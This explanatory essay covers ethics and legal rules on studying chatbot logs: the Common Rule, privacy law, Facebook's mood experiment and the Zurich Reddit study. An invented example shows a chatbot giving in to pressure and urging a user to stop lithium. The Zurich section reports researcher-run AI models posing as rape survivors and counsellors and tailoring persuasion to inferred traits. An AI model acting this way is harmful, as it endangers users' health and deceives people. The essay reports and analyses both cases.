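# Who may study chatbot conversations: company analytics, academic ethics review and independent safety research

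## How ethics rules came to bind universities and not companies

A company that runs a chatbot, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT or Anthropic with Claude, stores users' conversations in chat logs, along with data such as the time and the model version. Companies analyze these logs under the terms of service and privacy policy that users accept when they sign up, and do not seek separate consent for each study. An academic who wants to study the same logs must first obtain them and then usually submit the study to an institutional review board (IRB), a committee at a university or hospital that reviews research on people before it starts.

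The difference matters for safety because some chatbot harms appear only in real use, when many people talk to a model over weeks or months, and the logs are the best record of them. But the difference is easy to overstate, since companies must follow consumer protection and privacy law, and much research on stored text passes ethics review quickly or falls outside it. The division comes from American rules of the 1970s on medical experiments and from a decision about how to enforce them.

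### Tuskegee and the condition on grants

From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed the course of untreated syphilis in poor Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. Its doctors let the men believe they were receiving medical care, and withheld penicillin after it became the known cure in the 1940s. The study ended after a whistleblower, Peter Buxtun, gave documents to the Associated Press. In *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, the newsletter writer Gill (2026) quotes a passage from the *AMA Journal of Ethics* that puts Tuskegee beside the scandal at Willowbrook, an institution where researchers deliberately infected mentally disabled children with hepatitis.

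The National Research Act, passed by Congress in 1974, required IRB review at institutions that applied to the Public Health Service for research grants. It also set up a national commission, which published the Belmont Report in 1979. The report set out three principles: respect for persons (people decide for themselves whether to take part, the basis of informed consent), beneficence (researchers keep harm low and benefit high) and justice (the burdens of research do not all fall on people who are poor or confined). The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published its first regulations in 1974, and its successor, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), revised them in the early 1980s, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017). In 1991 more than a dozen federal departments and agencies adopted a shared text, known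 since then as the Common Rule.

Congress tied the ethics rules to grants, rather than regulating all research, because the government already attached such conditions to its funding. The Public Health Service had required committee review at the institutions it funded since 1966, and Congress in effect wrote that arrangement into statute in 1974. A grant condition requires no general power over everyone who studies people, because an institution that dislikes the condition can turn down the money. Grant conditions also covered much of the research that worried Congress at the time, since the federal government paid for a large share of biomedical research and had run the Tuskegee study itself.

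Ethics rules tied to federal funding left out privately funded research, but for medicines the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fills that gap. It has its own regulations on consent and review boards, and a drug maker that wants to sell its product has to follow them whoever paid for the trial. Ethics review therefore binds some companies as well as universities. A general-purpose chatbot, however, needs neither a federal research grant nor the FDA's approval, so its maker can launch it, watch how people use it and write up the results without falling under either set of rules.

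The government has considered extending the rules. Ghose's *An Overhaul for Human Research?* reported on an early proposal to bind every study at an institution that receives government funding, even a study that a drug company pays for. By the end of the rulemaking, in 2017, the agencies had dropped even a narrower proposal to cover clinical trials without federal money at such institutions. Neither proposal would have affected much chatbot research, because both applied through institutions that take federal money and would have left out companies that pay for their own research.

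### The Common Rule applied to a chat log

The current version of the Common Rule is the 2017 revision, which most institutions have had to follow since January 2019. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), still treated it as the rule in force in April 2026. HHS amended its part of the regulations in October 2024, but the notice in the Federal Register (2024) states that the changes were not substantive. Whether the rule covers a particular study of chat logs depends on a series of tests, and if a study fails an early one, the later ones do not apply.

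The rules apply only to research, which HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The phrase descends from the Belmont Report, which aimed to separate research from ordinary medical practice, where a doctor tries to help a particular patient. Product work closely resembles practice in this sense. Someone who reads logs to find out why a model gives bad advice, and then fixes the model, is not trying to learn about people in general. The test is what the work is designed to do, though people often treat publication as the sign of research.

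The rule's definition of research excludes journalism that focuses on specific individuals, so it doesn't cover a reporter who reads the chats of one dead teenager with his parents' permission. It also excludes public health surveillance, in which HHS's text expressly includes tracking "increases in injuries from using consumer products". A state health department could count psychiatric emergencies that involve chatbots without IRB review, but a university laboratory could do so without review only if a public health authority had requested or authorized the work.

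The next question is whether the research has a human subject. It does if the researcher interviews users or sets them tasks. If the researcher only reads stored text, it does only when the text is identifiable private information about a living person, so the logs of a user who has died are outside the rule, however intimate they are. Private information includes what a person provides for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect not to become public. The regulation's own example is a medical record, and a chat about one's health also fits the description. It fits even though the user has accepted a privacy policy under which company staff may read the chat, because the user can still expect that the chat will not be made public, and being read by a few people inside a company does not make it public.

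Information is identifiable if the investigator knows who the person is or could readily find out. This depends on who holds the data, so the same log can be identifiable at the company, which has the account details, but not at a laboratory that receives a copy without them. Federal guidance has long covered the intermediate case of coded data, where a number replaces the name and someone keeps the key. According to *FAQs from Applicants*, an older guide for people seeking federal grants, officials do not ordinarily regard such data as identifiable to an investigator who has signed an agreement with the keyholder that bars release of the key under any circumstances. Guidance from HHS (2018) keeps the principle that, under limited conditions, some secondary research on coded data does not involve human subjects.

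Chat logs contain identifying details in the messages themselves, so deleting the account number does not anonymize a user who mentions her street, her employer and her sister's wedding. The rule's drafters anticipated this kind of problem and told the agencies to reexamine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years. The Congressional Research Service reports that some commentators complain AI is making it easier to re-identify people in data that counts as anonymous. If they are right, fewer and fewer chat logs are non-identifiable, and a laboratory cannot make them so just by running a script that removes email addresses.

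Then there is the money. The rule applies to research that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. It has no exemption for companies as such: an "institution" can be public or private, and a chatbot company that took a National Science Foundation grant to study its users would have to comply for that study. What keeps companies out is that they pay for the work themselves. (Maryland, which by state law extends the federal rule to research on people whoever funds it, is an exception.)

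The federal rule does not, on its own terms, cover a professor with a grant from a private foundation either, but her university usually applies it to her anyway. Institutions that do federally funded research on people sign a Federalwide Assurance, a written promise to the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that oversees the rule. For years the form included a box that institutions could check to extend the promise to all their research. NCURA Magazine (2024), a periodical for research administrators, explained that checking the box gave OHRP the power to investigate a university's non-exempt studies even where HHS had paid for none of them. In March 2026 OHRP removed the box when it revised the assurance, partly to make clear that the regulations apply to research that HHS supports or conducts. OHRP noted that universities may still apply the Common Rule to all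 their research as internal policy, but without federal oversight of the extra studies.

Many universities also apply the federal regulations to research without federal money. Under the University of Maryland, Baltimore County's *Non-Federally Funded Research* (2025), the IRB follows the regulations for such research, with some exceptions. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Flexibility Policy* allows lighter review of minimal-risk studies that have no federal funding, though all research on people there remains subject to the IRB's policies. The foundation-funded professor's obligation therefore comes from her employer and can differ from one campus to the next. Since March 2026, a university that wants to relax that obligation has had one fewer federal form to deal with.

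A study that meets all these tests may still be exempt. The most important exemption for chat logs, 45 CFR 46.104(d)(4), covers "secondary research", the reuse of information that people gave for some other purpose. There are four ways to qualify, listed in full in the regulation and in the Social Security Administration's *Exempt research*. Two are of little use here, since one concerns health information under the federal medical privacy law and the other concerns the government's own records. The third applies when the information is publicly available, which would include conversations that users have posted themselves. The fourth applies when the investigator records the information so that nobody can readily identify the subjects from it, does not contact them and does not re-identify them.

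That last route lets the researcher see identifiable text, as long as what she writes down is not identifiable. She could read a thousand logs full of names and keep a spreadsheet with columns for the date, the model and whether the chatbot discouraged medical treatment. *FAQs from Applicants* describes an earlier version of the exemption that covered only material already "on the shelf" when the researcher applied, which would have ruled out a continuing feed of new chats. The present text has no such limit. The exemption can also apply to research on children. But it bans contact with users, so a study is not exempt if the researcher plans to warn users she finds in danger or to ask users six months later how they are.

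Exempt research still involves paperwork. The University of Oregon's *Exempt Review Changes* cites OHRP's recommendation that investigators not decide whether their own studies are exempt, and leaves that decision to a university office. This step is much smaller than full review.

If no exemption fits, researchers must by default get informed consent from every subject, which is unrealistic for a million logs. The IRB can waive consent under 45 CFR 46.116(f) if it makes five findings, paraphrased here from the Code of Federal Regulations (2019): (1) the research carries no more than minimal risk; (2) it could not practicably be done without the waiver; (3) it could not practicably be done using data without identifiers; (4) the waiver will not harm the subjects' rights and welfare; and (5) where appropriate, the subjects will get more information afterwards. Minimal risk means that harm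 or discomfort is no more likely and no greater than what people encounter in daily life or in a routine examination.

Only the risk of the research itself counts, so a chatbot's dangerous advice to someone does not make it dangerous to study the log. The study mainly adds the chance that private text leaks, and the Federal Register's preamble to the 2017 rule warns that such informational harms can be significant. The sensitivity of the text therefore affects the decision, even though the five findings do not mention it. Material from the Reagan-Udall Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports the FDA's work, describes boards as generally willing to waive consent for a preliminary look at records if the files are not particularly sensitive, the investigator has a plan for confidentiality, and the study could not practicably proceed if consent were required. A file of chats about homework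 would pass easily, but chats about psychosis require more thought, and two boards could well reach different decisions on the same file.

Ethics boards have also begun to ask about the AI tools researchers use. Since May 2026, the University of Michigan's application form has included questions about using AI to conduct a study, including to analyze data. The university's *AI Use in Human Research Studies* tells researchers to address the risk that an AI tool re-identifies people, and not to put identifiable or sensitive information into third-party AI tools that lack approval and a data protection agreement. A million chats are too many to read by hand, so the rule about tools may matter as much for this kind of research as the rule about consent.

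HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* lists a possible further revision of the Common Rule, with wider exemptions for some low-risk research. The *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* from the APLU, an association of public universities, listed it at the proposed-rule stage in July 2026. HHS had not yet published the text when Gill wrote about the plan on September 20, 2026.

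### Possession, review and contract

Ethics review is one of three constraints on research into chatbot conversations. The other two are access to data and contract terms. A company has the logs because it runs the service, while everyone else must get them from the company, from users or from a public source. The terms of service may forbid automated collection or certain kinds of testing and may allow the company to close an account. A company may also attach a separate agreement to data that it shares.

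| Gate | Company | University laboratory | Unaffiliated researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possession | Holds the logs already | Must obtain them from the company, from users or from a public source | Must obtain them in the same ways, usually with less to offer in return |
| Ethics review | Not compulsory unless federal money, the FDA or a state law brings it in | Compulsory under the federal rule or university policy, though often only as far as a finding of exemption | Not compulsory on the same conditions as for a company; a paid independent board is an option |
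| Contract terms | Writes the terms and must keep the promises in them | Must respect the terms of service and any data agreement | Must respect the same terms, with no university lawyers to help |

An unaffiliated researcher (right-hand column) is about as free of the Common Rule as OpenAI is, but this does her little good because she has no conversations to analyze. That makes it hard to blame ethics review for the advantage companies have.

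### One conversation, five readers

Marta, an invented user, lives in Ohio and takes lithium for bipolar disorder. Over three weeks, she tells a chatbot that she feels well and that the tablets make her hands shake. At first it suggests that she talk to her psychiatrist, but by the third week it agrees that she knows her own body and encourages her to stop taking lithium. The chat log contains her first name, the psychiatrist's surname and the clinic's town. The company's account records contain her full name and email address.

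An engineer at the company finds the log through an automatic filter for conversations about medication. He reads it, sees that the model gave in after repeated pressure, writes a test for that failure and passes it to the people who train the next version. He is repairing a product, which the Common Rule does not count as research, and no federal money is involved anyway. No IRB learns of his work. If the company has a procedure for users at risk, he can start it, and Marta may see a message urging her to call her doctor.

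His colleague in the research department wants to know how common the pattern is. She has a model search ten million conversations for it, checks a sample by hand, including Marta's log, and publishes a paper with the rate. This is research, and it uses identifiable private information, since the company can connect each log to an account. But the Common Rule does not apply because the company paid for the work. She may ask a commercial review board for an opinion, or the journal may ask for an ethics statement, but federal rules require neither.

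Now a professor of psychiatry joins the study. She helps define what counts as discouraging treatment, works on the statistics and co-authors the paper, but the company sends her only tables of counts. On one reading, she has no human subjects because she has obtained no identifiable information. But under older OHRP guidance, people who supply coded data are involved in conducting the research if they also analyze the data or co-author the paper. The company's employees then count as investigators on a joint project, and they can identify Marta even if the professor cannot. A cautious university would conclude that the project as a whole has human subjects and ask for a waiver of consent, while a less cautious one would consider only what the professor received and let her go ahead. Either decision is defensible, and Marta's position is the same under both.

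Suppose instead that Marta recovers, grows angry and downloads her chat history, then donates it to a university laboratory that collects such logs. The laboratory now has the data without needing the company to provide it. Its study faces a heavier review than the professor's, even though Marta has agreed to everything, because the laboratory is in contact with her and so cannot use the exemption for researchers who never contact their subjects. It needs her informed consent and, unless some other exemption fits, the approval of its IRB, which will probably want to know what the staff will do if a donor's log shows that she is currently in danger. If the laboratory wants to keep the log for studies it has not yet planned, the 2017 revision allows "broad consent", under which Marta agrees in advance to a described range of future research and the board carries out only a limited review. Even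 though the log came from a chatbot company, staff at a university with Michigan's policy could not paste it into a public chatbot for classification.

The unaffiliated researcher is a former engineer who studies chatbots at her own expense. She suspects that models give bad advice about medication when users press them, and she would like to see a log like Marta's. She doesn't need IRB approval, but she has no logs, and the company has no duty to give her any. She can open an account, pose as a user like Marta for three weeks and show that the model will give bad advice, though the terms of service may not allow this. She cannot find out whether it happens to one user in a hundred or one in a million, which the company's researcher learned by searching the company's own files.

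### The law that does bind companies

Consumer and privacy law give Marta some protection while the engineer reads her log. These laws mainly concern what the company promised and what it does with personal data.

The main federal law limiting what companies do with chats is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive practices. A company may use chats to improve its products if its privacy policy says it does. If it promises confidentiality and breaks the promise, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can take action against it. In 2023 the FTC made the online counseling service BetterHelp pay $7.8 million for sharing users' health data with advertisers such as Facebook after telling users it would stay private. The agency's staff have also warned AI companies that quietly changing their terms to allow new uses of data they already hold may be unfair or deceptive. The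 law does constrain companies, but a company sets many of the limits itself when it writes its privacy policy, which few users read.

The federal medical privacy law, HIPAA, covers health care providers, insurers and those who handle data for them. It generally does not protect what a person types into a consumer chatbot, even though it protects the same words when a patient says them to her psychiatrist.

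State law fills part of the gap. California's privacy statute gives residents the right to see and delete their data and to limit some uses of sensitive information. It also requires companies to use data only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which they collected it. A company can refuse a deletion request for the sake of public or peer-reviewed research only if, among other conditions, the user gave informed consent. Washington's My Health My Data Act is stricter about health data. Companies need consent to collect or use such data beyond what they need to provide the service the consumer asked for, and consumers can sue. If Marta had lived in Seattle, the company's lawyers would have had to decide whether a published study of medication chats was part of the service she had asked for. In Ohio, which has no comprehensive privacy statute, they could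 mostly rely on the privacy policy.

In the European Union, by contrast, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies both to universities and to any company that offers its service to people in the EU. Anyone who handles personal data must have a legal basis for each purpose they use it for. Health data has extra protection, and a company may process it only under a listed exception, such as explicit consent. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

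Within that stricter frame, the GDPR makes allowances for research. Article 5 treats reusing data for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose of collection, provided that the safeguards of Article 89 are in place, such as using no more data than necessary and replacing names with codes where possible. Article 9 allows research on health data where EU or national law provides for it. Company researchers can use these provisions as well as academics, because the regulation's preamble calls for a broad reading of scientific research that includes technological development and privately funded work. But European data protection authorities understand scientific research as a project that follows the methodological and ethical standards of its field, so a product team's weekly dashboard would probably not qualify. The treatment of a study in Europe therefore depends on its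 purpose and how carefully people do it, whereas in the United States it depends largely on who paid for it.

American privacy law also discourages companies from sharing conversations with outside researchers, an effect its drafters probably did not intend. When the engineer reads Marta's log, the data stays inside the company and he most likely complies with its privacy policy. If he sends the log to the professor, the company has disclosed a user's health information to an outsider, which is the kind of act that got BetterHelp into trouble. A careful company lawyer has good reason to approve the first and refuse the second, even when the professor's purpose is more public-spirited and her university would have overseen the data more closely.

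## The Facebook mood experiment and the dispute over company research

Social media companies faced the argument over research on users a decade before chatbot companies did, and much of it concerned one experiment. In January 2012 Facebook altered what 689,003 people saw of their friends' posts, without telling them, to learn whether seeing cheerful or gloomy posts would change the mood of their own. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock (2014) published the results almost two and a half years later in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. Kramer worked at Facebook, Hancock was a professor at Cornell University, and Guillory was Hancock's graduate student at the time of the study.

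### One week in January 2012

Facebook's main page, the News Feed, showed users only the friends' posts that an algorithm ranked as most relevant. For the week of January 11 to 18, the experiment added a second filter. Software classed a post as positive if it contained at least one word from a standard list of positive words, and as negative if it contained one from a negative list. For one group of users, each positive post had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user's ID, of being left out each time the feed loaded. The experiment hid negative posts from a second group in the same way. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random. The missing posts stayed visible on the friends' own pages.

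Kramer measured mood by running the same word lists over the users' own status updates and calculating the percentage of each person's words that were positive or negative. Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points compared with the control group, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Among people who saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06.

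These effects are tiny. The average participant who posted anything wrote about 200 words that week, so the largest effect amounts to one fewer positive word every five weeks. None of the effects exceeded 0.02 on Cohen's d, a standard measure of such differences, on which 0.2 conventionally counts as small. Even the smallest effect, according to the paper, would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across all of Facebook in early 2013. The change in how much people wrote was larger. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote about 3% fewer words, which is useful information for a company that depends on user activity.

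Word counts are a crude measure of mood. They score "not happy" as positive, and a person whose friends all seem miserable may withhold good news out of tact. Averages can also hide a larger effect on a few people. Nobody checked how users with depression fared during a week with fewer cheerful posts, and Facebook acknowledged that some participants may have been minors. The experiment probably had almost no effect on the typical user, but the published results can't rule out a larger effect on vulnerable users.

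### How the study passed between the rules

Nobody asked the 689,003 people for consent. The researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's Data Use Policy as informed consent, but the policy in force in January 2012 did not contain the word "research". The Laboratorium's *The Facebook Emotional Manipulation Study* (2014), a list of documents in the case, includes a *Forbes* report that Facebook got permission for research four months after the experiment.

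Cornell had promised the federal government that it would apply the Common Rule to all its research on people, but its IRB decided that it had nothing to review. According to the university's explanation, reproduced in The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014), Facebook had conducted the research independently and Hancock had seen only results, never user data, so the board concluded that he was "not directly engaged in human research".

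This is hard to reconcile with the paper's footnote, which credits all three authors with designing the research, but it has more support in federal guidance. Under a 2008 OHRP document, a university's involvement in research depends mainly on whether its own staff intervene with the subjects or obtain identifiable data about them. Helping to write the paper does not count. On this reading, Facebook performed all the acts that the rule regulates, but only Cornell had a duty to follow it.

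PNAS was the last possible check, since it required approval from an author's IRB. Susan Fiske, who edited the paper, told reporters the authors had said that Cornell approved their work on a "pre-existing dataset". "Presumably the data already existed when they applied to Cornell IRB," she told a journalist in an exchange that appeared on Retraction Watch. Fiske had chaired an IRB for a decade and thought the journal should not second-guess one. She seems to have interpreted Cornell's finding that no review was necessary as a favorable review.

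After the outcry, PNAS published Verma's *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* but did not retract the paper. Verma conceded that Facebook had no obligation to follow the Common Rule and that the rule did not stop the authors from using the data. But he was concerned that Facebook's methods may have been "not fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent" and of letting people opt out.

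### Grimmelmann and the Maryland statute

According to the "Emotional Contagion" chapter of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, the protests had two main themes: users had consented to nothing beyond the terms of service, and no third party had given the study a meaningful ethical review. James Grimmelmann, then a law professor at the University of Maryland, turned both complaints into a legal argument. In *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* (2015), he warned of "IRB laundering", in which a regulated institution escapes review by handing enough of the work to an unregulated one. If Cornell's reasoning held generally, a professor could design a risky experiment and avoid review by having a company carry it out.

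Grimmelmann and his colleague Leslie Meltzer Henry wrote to PNAS, OHRP and the Federal Trade Commission in July 2014, and to Maryland's attorney general, Douglas Gansler, in September. Their boldest claim, made in the Maryland letter, was that Facebook itself had broken the law. MediaPost reported that they wanted a court order to stop Facebook and the dating site OkCupid from experimenting on users without informed consent. OkCupid had told some pairs of users that they were a good match when its algorithm rated them a bad one, to see whether the suggestion alone would make them get along.

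The statute supports them on funding. FindLaw's *Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-2002* says nobody may conduct research using a human subject except in accordance with the federal regulations. This applies to "all research using a human subject", despite any federal provision that limits the regulations to certain research. The Maryland Attorney General (2002) read it the same way in advice to the governor when the bill passed.

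Facebook's lawyer replied that the law did not apply to the company. The statute uses the federal definition of research, so it covers only work designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, and Facebook could say that it had wanted to improve its product. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* sided with the company, arguing that Grimmelmann's reading would require an ethics board for a blog that rotates headlines to see which gets more clicks, or for a taste test between Coke and Pepsi.

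The definition excludes most of these examples, because a headline test is designed only to show which headline works on that site. It doesn't clearly exclude the mood experiment. The paper describes the experiment as a test of whether emotional posts are more engaging, which is a product question. But the experiment also tested a theory from psychology, two academics helped design it, and the paper presents the result as the first experimental evidence of massive-scale contagion. OkCupid's check on its own matching looks much more like product work.

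Grimmelmann's argument has other difficulties. The Maryland Attorney General's summary of the law refers to research "conducted in Maryland", and it is unclear whether that includes an experiment that a California company runs on a user in Baltimore. According to Justia's *Maryland Health*, the attorney general also may not duplicate a federal agency's enforcement, or sue at all if a federal agency has decided that an investigation is not warranted. Gansler brought no case, and no court has ruled on the argument. It is stronger than Techdirt allowed when a company publishes an experiment as science, but weak for ordinary product tests. If a court accepted it, companies would have a reason not to publish their results, because publication is much of the evidence that a test was meant to produce general knowledge.

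### Meyer and the A/B illusion

The bioethicist and lawyer Michelle Meyer thought secrecy was the more likely outcome of the affair. Within days of the outcry, she argued that an IRB could legitimately have approved the experiment. In July 2014, she and five co-authors warned in *Nature* that misjudging such studies would lead companies to run them in secret. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), she extended the argument to company experiments in general.

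Companies constantly change their products, and most changes don't legally require evidence of safety first. A company runs an A/B test when it gives version A to half its users and version B to the other half and compares them. If it gives everyone version A instead, it imposes the same untested change on more people and learns less. Meyer's term for finding the test more suspicious than the change is the "A/B illusion". Some researchers suspected before 2012 that friends' good news made people feel worse about their own lives. Had they been right, Facebook's ordinary feed would have been doing harm every day, and nobody would have known without a test. Facebook could also have changed its algorithm to hide cheerful posts from everybody without announcing it, and quite possibly nobody would have protested.

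The argument works only if both versions are acceptable in themselves. How persuasive it is also depends on how the company uses the result. If a company that earns money from advertising learns that people write less when they see fewer cheerful posts, it has a reason to show more cheerful posts, whether or not users are better off.

Meyer later tested whether people think this way. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Each participant read a short story in which someone imposed policy A, imposed policy B, or ran an experiment to compare them, and rated the decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). In the first study, a hospital director wanted to cut deadly infections by reminding doctors of safety steps, either on their ID badges or on a poster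 in the room. Other studies presented similar choices about self-driving cars, retirement plans and other fields.

| Scenario | Policy A | Policy B | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital safety reminders | 3.93 | 4.35 | 2.74 |
| Self-driving car design | 4.20 | 3.98 | 3.51 |
| Retirement plan enrollment | 3.76 | 3.90 | 3.27 |
| Basic income | 3.73 | 3.75 | 3.64 |

The experiment scored significantly lower in every field except basic income. Health care workers reacted much as the public did. In four of the studies, the team sorted people's stated reasons. Of those who read about an experiment, 18% complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy made the same complaint, although nobody in the policy stories had asked for consent either. Another 24% of those who read about an experiment objected to experimenting itself, using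 phrases like "guinea pigs".

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offered a simpler explanation. If 30% of people cannot eat a dessert with dairy and 30% cannot eat one with peanuts, as many as 60% could object to a test that hands out the two at random, even if none of them dislikes experiments. The retirement figures fit this well, with 19.4% objecting to each policy and 36.8% to the experiment. Since each of Meyer's participants had rated only one option, Dietvorst and his colleagues statistically paired ratings of A and B to estimate how each person would have rated the worse of the two. Over seven of the nine scenarios, the worse policy averaged 3.44 and the experiment 3.48, so the aversion disappeared. They thought the other two scenarios, the hospital reminders and a doctor choosing between blood pressure drugs, gave readers extra reasons to object.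 In the hospital scenario, for example, the director who runs the experiment withholds a possibly life-saving reminder from some patients for no stated reason.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, responded with five studies in which the same people rated both policies and the experiment. Many approved of each policy but disapproved of the experiment. This result answers the statistical objection and is good evidence that the A/B illusion exists. It is weaker evidence of how common the illusion is outside such scenarios, because the critics had already said that this design would not remove the extra reasons for objecting to an experiment.

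None of this shows that the illusion explains the anger at Facebook. Dietvorst and colleagues say the famous cases caused offense because they contained a policy people dislike in itself, such as lying to daters about their matches. Hiding friends' good news to see whether someone gets sadder may well be such a policy. In a July 2014 survey, 57% of respondents who had heard of the mood experiment said they would not want someone they cared about to be in it, but we can't tell from this whether they minded the test or the hidden posts.

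### Facebook's internal review

A former member of Facebook's data science team said that, at the time of the experiment, no internal board oversaw such studies and the team could run almost any test that did not annoy users. In October 2014 Facebook announced training for its researchers and closer review of work on sensitive subjects, such as emotions. Two employees, Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, described the review system in a 2016 law review article, which was the first public account of it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *W&L Law Review Publishes First-ever Disclosure of Facebook Internal Review Process*.

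A proposal went first to a manager who knew the research area and could approve it or send it on. Harder cases went to a standing group of five employees, including specialists in law and ethics. The group weighed the benefits to society, users and Facebook against the possible harm, and considered whether users would expect such a study and how the researchers would protect the data. The mood experiment would almost certainly have reached this group, though nobody outside Facebook can say whether it would have passed.

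Jackman and Kanerva argued for a separate system because existing ethical guidelines do not always address what researchers in industry face, according to The Living Library's *Evolving the IRB*. That is fair, since university boards have little experience with product tests run by the thousand. But Facebook's employees decided which studies reached its review group, and they also sat on it. Most members of a university's IRB work for the university too, but the Common Rule requires at least one member with no tie to it, and federal officials can inspect the board's records. Facebook had no duty to publish its review decisions or to keep the group.

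Schroeder (2016) argued that company experiments should have some outside oversight, a specific and legitimate purpose and as much informed consent as possible. The law professor Ryan Calo had already proposed "consumer subject review boards" for companies. But according to *The Facebook study and the Common Rule*, the prevailing view is that extending the federal rule to all research on people would be cumbersome and hard to enforce, given that most of the additional studies would carry little risk.

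### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Academic review can also fail users, as it did at the University of Zurich. On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The forum forbids undisclosed AI-generated comments. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Zurich researchers used AI models to post more than 1,700 comments there while posing as human users. In some comments, the AI claimed to be a rape survivor, a trauma counselor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some, a model first guessed the other user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from past posts to tailor the argument to that person. The researchers falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent. In a draft paper, they reported that the AI comments won deltas three to six times as often as human ones.

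An ethics committee at the university had reviewed the plan in April 2024. According to the university, the committee called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers informed nobody until they had finished, and they broke the forum's rule on AI comments. The forum's moderators say they also switched to personalized arguments partway through without consulting the committee again. The researchers could do this because the committee's opinions were recommendations and not legally binding.

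The moderators complained to the university and told the forum's users about the experiment in April 2025. The university had formally warned the lead researcher, but told the moderators that the project yielded important insights at minimal risk and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment deeply wrong both morally and legally and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter review and prior coordination with online communities. The researchers apologized for the disruption but maintained that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule, and that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it.

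Meyer's argument does not justify what the r/changemyview researchers did, because few people would accept filling a forum with invented rape survivors as a policy for everyone. The forum's users got more practical help from Reddit's lawyers than from the university's ethics committee. The case is evidence against ethics review that is only advisory. It is weaker evidence against American IRBs, which can refuse a study or stop one that departs from its approved plan.

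### Experiments on users and analysis of records

The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied the same question without deceiving anyone on the forum. The company had its models write replies to existing r/changemyview threads without posting them to Reddit, then asked human evaluators to compare them with the replies people had written.

Researchers have also studied emotional contagion from records, without changing anyone's feed. Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, including Kramer, used data from millions of Facebook users in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (2014), published three months before the PNAS paper. They studied the effect of rain, which made people's status messages gloomier and also affected the messages of their friends in other cities where it was dry. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, compared what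 Twitter users had seen with what they then wrote. They chose this method partly because of the ethical objections to manipulating content.

Only some of the objections to the mood experiment apply to studies of existing chat logs. Reading a log cannot make the person who wrote it sadder, and it involves no false persona. But the research still lacks outside review, and the company is still free to publish only the results that suit it. Privacy can be a bigger problem than in an experiment. Facebook's software counted words without any researcher seeing the text, whereas a study of chat logs usually needs a person or a model to read what someone wrote in confidence.

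The Common Rule makes a similar distinction. Changing a person's surroundings for research makes that person a human subject even if nobody records a name, while stored text has to be identifiable and may still be exempt. Maryland kept the federal exemptions, as its Attorney General advised in 2002, so even on Grimmelmann's reading a chatbot company could do a good deal of log analysis there without full IRB review, though it would need a reasonable process for deciding what is exempt. Meyer's point still applies fully to logs, because a company that releases a chatbot and never examines the conversations exposes its users to the same risks and learns nothing from them.

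Records are worse at showing causes. A chat log can show that a man's beliefs grew stranger over three weeks, but not whether they would have done so without the chatbot. Coviello's team could use rain to get around this problem because it falls on people whatever their mood, but few questions about chatbots offer a similar natural experiment. The most direct way to find out whether a new version of a model makes users more dependent on it is to give that version to some users at random and withhold it from others. Only the company can do that on the live service.

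## How researchers gained and lost access to social media data

Until 2018, academics could study much of what happened on Facebook and Twitter without asking either company to approve the study. Both companies ran application programming interfaces (APIs), which let computer programs request data in bulk. They had built the APIs mainly for app developers, but researchers could use them too. During the 2016 election, a researcher could collect every comment on a candidate's Facebook page, along with its time and the commenter's screen name, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

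### Cambridge Analytica

Facebook also used to let apps collect data about the friends of the people who installed them. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, offered a personality quiz as a Facebook app. About 270,000 people installed it, and through them he obtained data on as many as 87 million users. He collected the data through a company he had set up, not as a university project, and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that later worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. This became a worldwide scandal in March 2018.

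Facebook restricted its APIs within weeks. But it had already closed the route Kogan used, in 2015, so the new restrictions mostly affected other people, including those who collected comments from public pages. Twenty-nine researchers signed an open letter of protest, which Bruns (2018) published that April in *Facebook shuts the gate after the horse has bolted*. They argued that the changes would reduce independent oversight. According to Research Live's *Researchers say Facebook restrictions will hamper studies*, they also complained that Facebook was strengthening its position as the main seller of analysis about its users.

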